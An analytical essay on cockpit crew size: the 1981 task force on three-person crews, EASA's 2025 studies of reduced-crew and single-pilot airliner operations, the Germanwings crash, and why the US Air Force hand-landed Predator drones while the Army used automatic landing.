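Boeing claimed that two-person crews had the better safety record. The union objected that Boeing had counted wide-body jets, which had higher accident rates, in the three-person group. The union then added propeller-driven aircraft to the two-person group and got a result in its own favour. The FAA had also found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews, but it had not applied its own criteria consistently. When the task force applied them consistently, it excluded another 50 accidents and the difference was no longer significant.

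McLucas and colleagues therefore went back to the raw records of 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980 and noted 14 variables for each. They classed 74 as crew-related, meaning that official investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a probable cause or a factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
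| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Counting all accidents, three-person crews had more than twice as many per departure as two-person crews. This was the only difference the task force found statistically significant, and most of it came from the Boeing 747, which had a three-person crew. An event counted as an accident if anyone was seriously hurt, and most of the 747's accidents were injuries in turbulence. A jumbo jet carries hundreds of people for many hours, so there are more chances for someone to be thrown out of a seat, whatever the crew size.

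Crew-related accidents are a better guide, but which crew size looks safer depends on whether they are counted per departure or per hour. Three-person crews had 18 percent more of them per departure, while two-person crews had 65 percent more per hour. The results differ because two-person crews flew shorter flights. Dividing the rate per departure by the rate per hour gives an average flight of about 1.8 hours for three-person crews (1.73 ÷ 0.96) and 0.9 hours for two-person crews (1.46 ÷ 1.58). Two-person crews therefore made about twice as many take-offs and landings per hour, and because most crew-related accidents happened during those phases, the hourly rate makes short flights look worse.

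The task force preferred to compare accident rates per departure, which is the usual and sensible choice, but the number of accidents was small. The published rates imply that two-person crews had about 23 of the 74 crew-related accidents. At the three-person rate per departure, they would have had about 27. A difference of four accidents in ten years could easily be due to chance.

The two groups also flew different aircraft. Two-person crews flew small twin-engined jets, while three-person crews flew everything from the 737 to the 747. The 737 was the fairest comparison because some airlines flew it with two people and others with three. The task force found no significant difference there either.

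It concluded that the two kinds of crew had "statistically indistinguishable safety records". It judged from this, and from more than 19 million departures with two-person crews since the 1960s, that aircraft flown by two were "at least as safe". The data don't support that judgment, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The union had also claimed only an extra margin of safety, which might not show up in figures like these.

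### The evidence for a third person

Some of the other evidence favoured the union. NASA ran a voluntary scheme through which pilots and air traffic controllers reported hazards, including their own mistakes. Among reports from May 1978 to June 1980, the task force found 282 cases of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, 149 of them involving twin-engined aircraft. The reports did not record crew size, but the task force's analysts identified it from the narratives in 86 of the 149 cases and divided the other 63 between crew sizes in proportion to traffic. On that basis, two-person crews very probably had a significantly higher rate of reported altitude deviations. They also reported more problems with distractions.

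The task force then examined near-collisions in which a three-person crew had noticed the other aircraft in time to avoid it. The third crew member saw it first in 37 percent of them, slightly more than an equal share, despite having a poorer view than the pilots. With a crew of two, some of those encounters might have ended in a collision, though in others a pilot would presumably have seen the aircraft a moment later.

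McLucas and colleagues did not dispute these findings, but they gave them little weight. The reports were voluntary and unverified, and the analysts had to infer the crew size. The task force expected that if two-person crews made more dangerous mistakes, they would also have more accidents or violate regulations more often, but it found neither. Official investigators had also studied 17 approach and landing accidents. Twelve involved three-person crews, and the third member had warned the pilot of a deviation in only two of those twelve.

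Other collision data were little help. Three-person crews reported about 25 near-collisions per million departures and two-person crews about 15, but the rates per hour were almost equal. The higher rate may even count in favour of a third crew member, who can notice near-collisions that two pilots would miss. Mid-air collisions were too rare to settle the question. From 1967 to 1979, there were five with two-person crews and six with three-person crews, excluding one with an extra captain in the cockpit. The rate per departure was higher for two-person crews, but not significantly.

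The union also cited a trial from 1969, run jointly with United, in which the third person on a 737 spotted more traffic than either pilot. The task force found this unconvincing because everyone in the cockpit had a stake in the result. It also counted 59 cases of pilots incapacitated by illness in flight from 1971 to 1980, ten of them in two-person crews. No known case had led to a fatal accident on a scheduled US airline.

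The task force thought both collisions and distractions had better remedies than another crew member. It wanted electronic collision-avoidance systems, and it wanted airlines to stop bothering pilots with meals, announcements and passengers' problems at busy moments. This is a reasonable answer to the altitude data, but it depends on somebody carrying out the remedies.

The union had asked for a more direct test, in which crews of two and three would fly each new aircraft through realistic scenarios. The task force refused, saying that differences in training, experience, personality and cockpit design would hide the effect of crew size. That objection may have been right, but the accident comparison had several of the same problems. The burden of proof had also shifted since 1948, when the airlines failed to persuade the government that two people were enough. By 1981 the union had to prove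 the value of a third.

### Motives and habits

McLucas and colleagues thought it wrong to say that the union cared only about jobs or the manufacturers only about profit. They reasoned that pilots would lose jobs if needless costs ruined the airlines, and that manufacturers would lose sales if crashes frightened passengers away. This argument is more convincing for large changes than for small ones. A union can gain from keeping a third pilot whose salary will not bankrupt the airline, and an airline can gain from removing that pilot even if doing so might cause a crash once in several decades.

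Komons wrote more bluntly in FAA World that if safety had been the only issue, one might have expected reasonable people to look at the evidence and agree. He also quoted Homer Mouden of the Flight Safety Foundation, whose view fits the history best. Mouden believed that the union sincerely saw a safety issue and was also influenced by the wish to keep jobs.

The task force also found, in talking to individual pilots, that those used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those used to two-person crews tended to think they were. It gave no numbers, and these were conversations rather than a survey. But the pattern fits what happened at Delta, whose pilots flew the DC-9 with two and were content, and at United, whose pilots flew the 737 with three and thought the third crew member essential.

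Self-interest does not fully explain this disagreement, because more cockpit seats meant more jobs for pilots at Delta too. Habit could have led pilots on both sides to sincere beliefs, much as it did the naval officers Morison studied. But habit is not the whole explanation either, because United's pilots had more existing jobs to lose. A pilot's confidence in a particular crew size is weak evidence for that size if he has rarely flown with any other.

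### After the verdict

The task force reported in July 1981 that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It thought the same would probably be true of the Boeing 757 and 767, which were still in development. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) called the decision a blow to the union, but O'Donnell kept his promise to accept it.

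The members gave way surprisingly easily. In August, United's pilots ratified a contract that let the airline fly the 737 with a crew of two and the 767 with whatever crew the FAA approved. They had been the strongest opponents of two-person crews, and United had flown the 737 with three since 1968, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. But Congress had deregulated the airlines in 1978, and United now had to compete with airlines that paid for one fewer pilot per flight. An official representing United's pilots said the extra pilot had put them "in a very unfavorable competitive position". As with DuPont's reversal on CFCs, the evidence and the pilots' interests had changed at the same time.

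Tom Ashwood, a former union officer, later told Hopkins that the inquiry was a set-up between O'Donnell and the transportation secretary, and that people knew its result beforehand. Hopkins offers no document to support this, but he quotes a close aide who said that O'Donnell had never really believed the DC-9 needed a third person. A verdict against the union may therefore have given O'Donnell a convenient way out.

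Two-person cockpits then became standard, and flying became safer. In the 1970s, the fatal accident rate for the US jets in the task force's study stayed between zero and one per million departures. In 2025, the world's airlines had about 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights, according to IATA. The comparison shows that other improvements outweighed any harm from removing the third crew member. It cannot show that there was no harm, because the two rates cover different fleets, and because engines, training and collision warnings have all improved since the 1970s. Two-person crews also still had a second pilot who could land the aircraft if the first could not.

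## Is an airliner safer with two pilots than with one?

If airlines removed one of the two remaining pilots, nobody aboard could take over from the other. Manufacturers have still asked European regulators to consider allowing flights with fewer pilots, because automation already handles much of the work during cruise.

US rules require at least two pilots on an airliner, though small charter and commuter aircraft may fly with one. In Europe, commercial flights need two pilots in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to Zon and Roelen's *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025).

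The manufacturers are considering two changes. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but during cruise one would fly alone while the other rested. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be aboard for the whole flight.

eMCO is closer to current practice than it sounds. European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, then take another 20 minutes to wake up properly, while a colleague flies alone. Long-haul flights also carry extra pilots so that the crew can sleep in turns. Under eMCO, a pilot would fly alone for up to two and a half hours at a time, and two pilots could make some long flights that now need three or four.

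### What the second pilot does

Normally one pilot flies while the other talks to air traffic control, watches the instruments and checks the first pilot's actions. In an emergency there is more work to share. For example, a pilot who smells burning but can't see a fire has to look for the source by switching off part of the electrical or air-conditioning system, waiting to see whether the smell changes, and then trying another part. The pilot may have to do this in an oxygen mask and smoke goggles while planning a landing at an unfamiliar airport.

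The second pilot also catches mistakes. A pilot may correctly repeat a heading to the controller and then set a different one on the autopilot. A colleague who heard the instruction can notice the difference, whereas a pilot checking their own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Zon and Roelen think software could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision.

A third job is to take over if a colleague falls ill, and a fourth is to stop a colleague from crashing the aircraft on purpose. But the same problem can disable both pilots. In 2005, both pilots of a Helios Airways airliner lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft crashed.

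### How often does a pilot need replacing?

The strongest evidence for a second pilot comes from medical emergencies. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite US figures for 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and in every case the other pilot recovered the aircraft. In charter and similar flying there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all of them on flights with a single pilot.

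The contrast may be exaggerated, because the figures come from accident investigators. A charter pilot who fainted, recovered and landed safely might not appear in them. Small aircraft are also a poor guide to how safe a single-pilot airliner would be overall. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for them, partly because a crash kills fewer people, and their pilots may have less training and simpler equipment. But these differences matter less when the only pilot collapses, because even a better-built aircraft would not land itself unless it was designed to.

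Aviation doctors have a rule of thumb that shows how much they rely on the second pilot. Under the "1 percent rule", a pilot may fly in a crew of two if their risk of incapacitation is no more than 1 percent a year, which is about one in a million per hour. The usual justification assumes that only a tenth of a flight is so critical that a sudden collapse could cause a crash, and that the other pilot would fail to save the aircraft in one of every hundred such cases. Multiplying these gives

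1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000,

or one crash per billion hours. The last two numbers are rough assumptions, but on this reasoning the second pilot makes a collapse a thousand times less likely to end in a crash.

Most pilots are healthier than the rule requires. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites a US study that found up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck give the same figure per 10 million hours, apparently by mistake.) With one pilot instead of two, there would be about half as many, or 0.2 per million hours. Assuming an average flight of two hours, the world's airlines had about 0.1 fatal accidents per million flight hours in 2025. If every lone pilot's incapacitation caused a fatal crash, incapacitation alone would cause about twice as many fatal accidents as all causes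 do now.

That estimate is too high, because many incapacitations are partial. In a 1991 survey of airline pilots, 58 percent of incapacitations were stomach or bowel trouble, and a pilot with food poisoning may still be able to land. But even if only one in four incapacitations caused a crash, fatal accidents would rise by half. Single-pilot airliners would therefore need some other way to land safely when the pilot can't. Under eMCO the danger is smaller because a second pilot is aboard, but someone or something has to notice the problem and wake that pilot.

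Milder problems are much more common and harder to count. Roelen and colleagues surveyed European pilots in late 2023 and analysed 6,300 responses. On average, the pilots reported noticing a subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, thousands of times the rate of recorded medical incapacitations. The survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", so the answers probably include a lot of ordinary tiredness. Unions also helped to distribute the survey, and pilots worried about having to fly without a colleague may have been keener to reply. The result suggests that pilots often have to monitor each other, but it does not show that each report was a narrowly avoided accident.

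### The European study

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the largest recent study of the question and published its conclusions in June 2025. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the work, and the German Aerospace Centre ran the simulator experiments. They wanted to know whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots. Zon and Roelen compared how a lone pilot and a normal crew would deal with more than twenty situations, from a fuel leak to a call from the cabin. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, the survey and the two experiments.

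They concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". One reason is that no available device detects an ill pilot as reliably as a colleague does. In a 1971 experiment in which pilots simulated subtle incapacitation, their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, averaging a minute and a half. A colleague can see sweating or odd behaviour and ask what is wrong. Boeing has a system that displays a message if nobody has touched certain controls for a set time, but during cruise a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch them. Heart and brain sensors give false alarms, and pilots may refuse to wear them. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and cargo flights often have no flight attendants.

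Waking the other pilot creates a further delay. People often think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia, and Zon and Roelen found research in which it lasted up to 35 minutes. Some emergencies allow much less time. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time.

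Toilet breaks are another problem. The lone pilot must stay strapped in throughout the other pilot's rest period, which would last two and a half hours under the proposals, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about once every two hours on average. A pilot who can't wait would leave the aircraft to someone who has only just woken up.

### What happened in the simulators

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, tested fatigue in an Airbus A320 simulator. They could recruit only five crews in ten months, partly because the topic was "politically sensitive" among pilots and the researchers offered no pay. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after less than four hours' sleep and began the simulated flight at 6. One pilot in each crew then flew alone while the other slept in the next seat.

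Four of the five lone pilots reported high fatigue, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Being alone, the early start, and a ban on coffee and snacks may all have contributed. No normal crew flew the same route for comparison, so Fischer and colleagues could not separate these causes.

The results on sleep inertia were more reassuring. For three crews, the researchers closed the destination airport after 67 minutes, which forced the lone pilot to wake the other. Three minutes later, the researchers set an engine on fire. These crews pressed the fire button about a minute after the warning, as did the two crews whose resting pilot had been awake for an hour. But one of the three woken pilots did not feel fit to help, so his colleague did both jobs. The test was also fairly mild, because the woken pilots whose sleep the researchers could record had been sleeping only lightly.

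Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, studied the decisions of nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew flew one flight with a sick passenger and another on which two hydraulic systems failed. On each flight, the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone until the problem arose. On eight of the 18 flights, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to return to duty. The crews later changed four of those choices.

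A decision that was later changed was not always a mistake, but one pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that strong winds had closed the airport. He found his error while explaining the situation to the captain. In another crew, the captain was already back in his seat when he also chose Lisbon at first and missed the notice about it. That crew ended up going to Rabat. So experienced captains make this mistake too, and discussing a plan gives two pilots a chance to catch it.

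The returning captains were supposed to spend 15 minutes recovering from sleep before they acted or joined in decisions, but they broke this rule in 11 of the 18 flights. Waiting must have been especially hard because none of them had slept. The researchers had sent them to a briefing room or a coffee bar. But a captain who wakes up to a double hydraulic failure will probably also be tempted to step in early, and a safety case shouldn't depend on his waiting.

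No crew in this experiment flew the whole emergency with both pilots present, so it can show what might go wrong when a pilot is alone, but not how much more often that would happen than with two.

An earlier American study compared crew sizes more directly. In *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (2017), Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA, working with the Federal Aviation Administration, tested how crews of different sizes handled equipment failures in a motion simulator. Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload and rated safety and their own performance as significantly worse, but every crew, including the lone pilots, overcame the failures. This suggests that a healthy, alert pilot can often cope alone in a current cockpit, but with less spare capacity if something else goes wrong. The study did not establish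 how often lone pilots would fail to cope.

### What "not demonstrated" means

The European result shows only that eMCO's supporters have not met the burden of proof. If the pilots' unions had to prove that eMCO would be more dangerous, these experiments would not be enough either.

The result also depends on which cockpit the researchers assumed. EASA notes that they took current designs as the reference, while manufacturers propose to add new equipment. Zon and Roelen complain repeatedly that the manufacturers did not provide details of this equipment, so they could not judge whether it would work. A company can fairly keep an unfinished design private, but it can't then expect a regulator to count that design as evidence of safety.

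The findings still weigh against eMCO in today's aircraft. The researchers identified specific jobs that a second pilot does and found no adequate replacement for several of them. Better-rested pilots might offset some of the risk, but the researchers could not tell whether pilots would be less tired. The case against full single-pilot operations in today's airliners is much stronger, because there would be no second pilot on board to wake.

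### Germanwings

On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 left the cockpit for a break. The copilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Airlines had fitted reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the captain could not get back in.

The crash shows that a human in the cockpit is not always a safeguard, because the aircraft was working properly and the danger came from the person controlling it. The copilot acted when he was alone, which was possible because the two-pilot rule requires two pilots on the flight but does not require both to stay in their seats.

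Three days later, EASA recommended that airlines always keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit. A flight attendant would usually come in when a pilot left. In 2016 the agency let airlines decide after assessing the risks, and Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017. German airlines argued that it did not make flying safer and that opening the door more often created a security risk.

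This rule was short-lived, which makes it harder to defend the second pilot mainly as a guard. Regulators and airlines concluded that they could tolerate a pilot being alone for a few minutes. But eMCO would extend those minutes to more than two hours, with the only other pilot asleep. A pilot planning to crash could also choose when to do it. The security-threat scenario in Zon and Roelen's risk assessment covers bombs, hijackers and unruly passengers, but not a deliberate act by a pilot.

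Better medical checks can help only so much. Roelen and colleagues estimate that aviation doctors miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences. That fear is understandable, but here pilots' interest in keeping their jobs conflicts directly with safety. A computer that stopped a pilot from flying into a mountain would be another defence, but manufacturers would have to give it the power to overrule the pilot and be sure that it never did so by mistake.

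### Who would gain?

Pilots' unions campaign for two-pilot crews under the slogan "Safety Starts with 2". In 2026 a federation of transport workers' unions also linked cockpit crews to jobs across aviation, which may be a good argument about employment but is not evidence about accident rates.

The American pilots' union made a similar case for a third crew member before 1981, with much the same financial interest. The evidence for a second pilot is stronger. The presidential task force found no clear reduction in accidents from a third crew member, whereas second pilots have repeatedly landed aircraft safely after a colleague collapsed. The unions were probably wrong about the third crew member, which is a reason to check their claims about the second pilot but not to assume those claims are false.

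On the other hand, an airline could save the salaries of relief pilots on long flights. In 2021 Reuters reported that Cathay Pacific and Airbus were working on long-haul A350 flights with one pilot in the cockpit for much of the time, and hoped to start in 2025. Zon and Roelen expect little economic benefit unless regulators also let a crew of two work longer hours, and they found no sign that this would happen. Airlines would also have to pay for new equipment and training.

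If regulators did allow longer hours, that would create a new danger. Pilots in the A350 experiment pointed out that a flight might then depend on each pilot getting the planned rest. Waking a colleague early could use up the crew's permitted working time and force them to land short of their destination. First officers already worried about waking a captain for no good reason, and some in the experiment said they would have waited longer to do so on a real flight.

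An airline that wants eMCO to give pilots more rest could introduce it on long flights and still carry the relief pilot. If an airline is interested only when it can remove that pilot, saving money is probably its main reason. Airbus seems to have expected pilots to object over professional identity as well as jobs, since a 2022 presentation on eMCO included preserving the "pilot's role and responsibilities" among its design aims.

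The dispute affected how the study was run. The researchers consulted pilots' associations, airlines and manufacturers, but limited their public outreach because the subject was "very sensitive", according to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025). They cancelled a planned LinkedIn account, stopped updating their website at EASA's request and stayed away from public conferences. They also replaced a planned public closing event for at least 50 outsiders with a restricted one that had 28 participants. EASA published the reports, so anyone can examine the evidence, but a more open process might have made it easier for both sides to trust the result.

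### Rules and technology after the study

Two-pilot crews remain the rule on airliners in late 2026. EASA's rulemaking now focuses on what it calls a "Smart Cockpit", with equipment that reduces pilots' workload and monitors their alertness. It wants airlines to use this equipment with two pilots first, and will consider smaller crews only if the equipment proves effective.

This is a sensible way to collect evidence without removing anyone. If a monitor reports that a pilot has fallen asleep, the other pilot can confirm whether it is right. Airlines could learn how often it misses a case or gives a false alarm. They would still not learn how a pilot behaves after two hours alone, and a system that works well as a second opinion might do worse as the only check on the pilot. The sensors also need a good deal more work. Hamann et al. (2026) review brain measurements and eye-tracking as ways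 to detect mental fatigue in the cockpit, and find limitations and open problems with each.

Automatic landing has progressed further. Some small aircraft have an emergency system that chooses an airport, flies there and lands if a passenger presses a button or the system detects that the pilot is not responding. US regulators first approved Garmin's version in 2020. In December 2025 it landed a Beechcraft King Air in Colorado after the aircraft lost cabin pressure, which Garmin called the system's first use in a real emergency. The two pilots aboard were conscious and had put on oxygen masks, but chose to leave the system in control. The flight therefore did not show whether the system could recognise a pilot who was subtly ill.

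Airbus has tested automatic diversion and landing on an A350, but an airliner would need more than that to fly safely with one pilot. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that if the pilot collapsed during take-off, there would be almost no time to react, so the aircraft would have to detect the collapse at once and then either stop or continue by itself. They conclude that a single-pilot airliner would in practice have to be able to fly itself. They also considered having a pilot on the ground take over, which would require a secure and reliable radio link. If each aircraft had its own ground pilot for the whole flight, they saw no advantage over keeping two pilots aboard.

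If an airliner could fly itself, the remaining pilot's main job would be to make decisions in situations the designers had not foreseen. Those decisions might resemble choosing a diversion airport in the A350 experiment, where several lone pilots changed their plans after talking to a colleague.

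## Why did the US Air Force have pilots fly its drones by hand?

Nobody was aboard a Predator drone, so a crash usually destroyed the aircraft but killed no one. The US Air Force still had an officer trained as a pilot fly each one and land it by hand, while the US Army relied on enlisted soldiers and a computer to fly a closely related aircraft. The two services' drones make it possible to consider separately whether a person should do a task and whether that person must be a pilot, which is hard to do with an airliner.

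### How a Predator landed

Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* describes how two crews shared a Predator flight. A crew at an airfield near the war launched the aircraft over a local radio link, then handed it over by satellite to pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, who flew the mission. The local crew took it back for the landing because commands from Nevada took time to reach an aircraft thousands of miles away, and that delay was dangerous close to the ground.

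The local crew still had a hard job. Brigadier General Guy Walsh, who commanded the wing at Kandahar in Afghanistan, told Route Fifty that a Predator pilot typed on a keyboard and saw the world as if "through a soda straw". The aircraft was very light by the end of a mission, and Walsh compared it to a paper airplane in a strong crosswind. A pilot in the United States might divert to a runway that faced into the wind, but Afghanistan had few other runways to use.

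The Army's system used a small radar beside the runway to track a transponder on the drone. A computer compared the drone's position with the correct path to the runway and sent it commands for speed, pitch and roll. If a gust pushed the drone too far off the path, the computer made it climb away and try again. An Army operator was therefore at most on the loop during the landing, whereas an Air Force pilot, who landed the drone by hand, was in it. A manager at AAI, which made the Army's smaller Shadow drone, was promoting his company's product when he said the system had handled more than 100,000 missions and caused very few landing incidents.

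### How many Predators would automatic landing have saved?

In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing weapons buyer, criticised the Air Force for having pilots fly its drones by hand and said it had lost a third of its 183 Predators. *Young Slams AF Over UAVs* (2009) reports that his spokesman later corrected the figures. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 in Class A mishaps, the most serious category, which then meant a destroyed aircraft or at least $1 million of damage. Investigators attributed 36 percent of the 65 to human error, and "about 15 percent of the total" had happened during landing.

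The spokesman did not say which total he meant. If he meant the 195 aircraft bought, landings destroyed about 29 Predators, more than the 23 or so losses attributed to human error of any kind. If he meant the 65 aircraft lost, landings destroyed about ten. Other reports support the smaller number. A defence official told Stars and Stripes, the military newspaper, that roughly half of the human-error losses happened during landing. Malenic, in *Pentagon Raps Air Force For Omitting Auto-Landing Feature On Predator Drones*, quotes Young as saying that automatic landing could have prevented "probably a sixth" of the losses.

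| Statement in 2009 | Calculation | Predators |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent of losses happened during landing | 15% of 65 | about 10 |
| Half of the human-error losses happened during landing | half of 36% of 65 | about 12 |
| Automatic landing could have prevented a sixth of losses | 65 ÷ 6 | about 11 |
| Automatic landing and better ground stations would together cut losses by a quarter | 25% of 65 | about 16 |

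Automatic landing might therefore have saved ten to twelve aircraft in 15 years. Young put the price of a Predator at $3 million to $4 million, so the losses came to between $30 million and $48 million. This estimate is probably too high, because some aircraft may have crashed on landing for reasons a computer could not have fixed, such as a failing engine. Nobody had yet estimated the cost of refitting the fleet. The Air Force was also planning to stop buying Predators and move to the larger Reaper, so it would have had only a few years to recover that cost.

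Young was right that landing by hand destroyed aircraft, but it accounted for only about a sixth of the losses. His comparison with the Army was weaker, because he said the Army had lost "an insignificant fraction" of its drones thanks to automatic landing, but his spokesman admitted that the Pentagon had no similar crash data for the Army's Shadow drone.

### The Air Force's reply

Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is published by an association that supports the Air Force, defended the service by citing the war and the lack of a landing system for the Predator. The Air Force was keeping 35 patrols of Predators and Reapers in the air at once, and the Pentagon wanted as many as it could get. The magazine also argued that local landing crews were already solving the problem of signal delay, which had been a leading cause of landing accidents. An officer who coordinated the service's drone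 activities said that it would eventually put automatic landing on its large drones, according to Malenic's follow-up, *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses*.

The claim that no system was available is true only in the sense that the Air Force had none ready to install in 2009. The Army's Sky Warrior, later called the Gray Eagle, was a variant of the Predator from the same contractor, as GAO, the US Congress's audit office, noted that year. If engineers could design automatic landing into the Sky Warrior, they could presumably have designed it into the Predator, had the Air Force asked early enough. But in 2009 even the Sky Warrior was not expected in combat until about 2013, and grounding Predators for a refit would have taken patrols away from troops.

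The use of local crews partly supports the Air Force's position. If signal delay caused some of the ten landing losses, moving crews closer would have reduced that risk, and automatic landing would have saved fewer aircraft in future than the record since 1994 suggests. But local crews still struggled with crosswinds at Kandahar.

Pilots' attachment to hand flying can't be the whole explanation, because the Air Force's Global Hawk already landed itself. The Air Force accepted automatic landings once the aircraft could make them, but it was much slower to drop the requirement that the person in charge be a pilot and an officer.

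Meanwhile, the Predator became safer under its human pilots. Its flying hours tripled between 2007 and 2011, and its accident rate fell to near that of the F-16 fighter, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement*. An analyst at the center credited better pilot training and changes to the airframe. During this period, the military doubled the dollar amount of damage that makes an accident a Class A mishap, which can make a rate look better than it is, but a destroyed Predator still cost enough to count.

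### The Army's own accidents

Young's comparison counted only Class A mishaps, a measure that would later miss almost all of the Army's Shadow accidents. From 2011 to 2017 the Army's Shadows had 271 accidents, only one of them Class A, according to C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018). A Shadow was so cheap that the Army could destroy one without doing a million dollars of damage. In 2011 the Army had 69 Shadow accidents, or one for every 1,839 hours of flying.

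The Gray Eagle is a fairer comparison for the Predator. It had 35 Class A mishaps in the same seven years. At least eleven seem to have involved engine problems, and seven followed a lost control link. In four, the aircraft did something nobody had commanded. Three aircraft hit mountains, and two ran out of fuel while circling. A perfect automatic landing system would not have prevented any of these.

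The Army's Gray Eagle, which lands itself, crashed almost as often per flight hour as the Air Force's hand-landed Predator had years before. The Gray Eagle averaged 6.03 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours over five years, according to the U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center's *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that an Air Force commander put the Predator's rate at about 6.6 accidents when his fleet was flying roughly 150,000 hours a year. He thought it "unfair" to call this high, since a small fleet that flies constantly will lose a large share of its aircraft even if each flight is reasonably safe.

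Automatic landing may still have prevented some accidents. If 15 percent of Predator losses happened during landing, preventing all of them would have cut a rate of 6.6 only to about 5.6. Differences in engines, weather and missions could easily hide an improvement that small. The rates also vary widely from year to year. The Gray Eagle's rate was 1.55 in 2024, based on one mishap in 64,516 hours, but another mishap soon after the next fiscal year began pushed the new year's rate above 10. Air Force drones of all types had a rate of 2.91 in 2023, their worst since 2016, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). These numbers don't show that either service's way of landing drones was safer.

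Automating the flying did not rid the Army of human error, because crews still made mistakes in setting up the automation. Koch (2021), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, attributed an average of 41 percent of the Gray Eagle's mishaps over five years to human error, compared with 36 percent of the Predator losses Young complained about. The two figures cover different classes of accident, so the gap between them means little. In one of Koch's examples, the crew had not loaded the terrain data, and their aircraft flew into the ground. Another crew entered the wrong settings for a lost link and pointed an antenna the wrong way, and their aircraft ran out of fuel. A third launched in the wrong flight mode, and the nose dropped straight after take-off.

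### Officers and sergeants

The Army's enlisted operators had never flown a conventional aircraft. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* quotes an Army sergeant, qualified on the Shadow and the Sky Warrior, who called earlier training in crewed aircraft "irrelevant" to flying drones. He thought the Air Force was trying to take the Army's drones away as a matter of principle, and he resented being told that he flew an Xbox. This was a dispute over jurisdiction in Abbott's sense, and the sergeant had a stake in it too, because the Air Force's standard would have disqualified him.

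Hand flying gave the Air Force a reason to want conventional pilots. Someone landing a light aircraft in a crosswind by looking at a screen could well benefit from having landed aircraft from the cockpit. But neither the Air Force nor the Army compared officers with sergeants on the same aircraft, so the Air Force's claim that pilots did better was never tested.

The Air Force soon weakened its requirement. In September 2009, it graduated its first class of pilots trained specifically for drones; their training was half as long as other pilots' and took place almost entirely on the ground, Stars and Stripes reported. By 2014, people who had never flown before were completing combat missions, and an Air Force colonel said that commanders in the field were exceedingly pleased with them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Are RPA Pilots the New Normal?*. The colonel was defending his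 own service's programme and gave no accident rates, but the Air Force is unlikely to have expanded the training if its graduates had kept crashing.

These graduates were still officers, and Congress pressed the Air Force to accept enlisted pilots as well. The service was short of drone pilots. Its patrols had grown ninefold between 2007 and 2015, and many pilots were exhausted and leaving. A law for the 2017 fiscal year ordered the Air Force to train enlisted pilots. Robert Kinney and David Rayman, two air officers writing in the US Army War College's online journal War Room, say it complied narrowly. It opened only the Global Hawk to enlisted pilots and planned to train 100 of them by 2020. The Global Hawk is unarmed and flown by computer, and its units already had more officer pilots than they needed.

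A general had objected that the real shortage was of instructors, so finding more candidates would not help. That is a reasonable objection to the law, but it does not explain why the Air Force assigned enlisted pilots where there was no shortage. A desire to keep armed aircraft for officers explains that better. Caution might also explain it, since an unarmed drone that flies itself is a sensible place to start.

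### The price of flying a drone

Drone pilots had low status in the Air Force. In 2009, Stars and Stripes compared the service to a high school in which fighter pilots were the athletes and drone pilots were the audio-visual club. The Air Force was sending 100 pilots a year straight from flight school to drones, and none had volunteered. A former F-16 pilot told cadets that drone pilots would meet fewer women in bars but would never be irrelevant in a battle. Officials were considering a new name for drones that included the words "remotely piloted", to emphasise that the job centred on a pilot, and the Air Force later adopted "remotely piloted aircraft".

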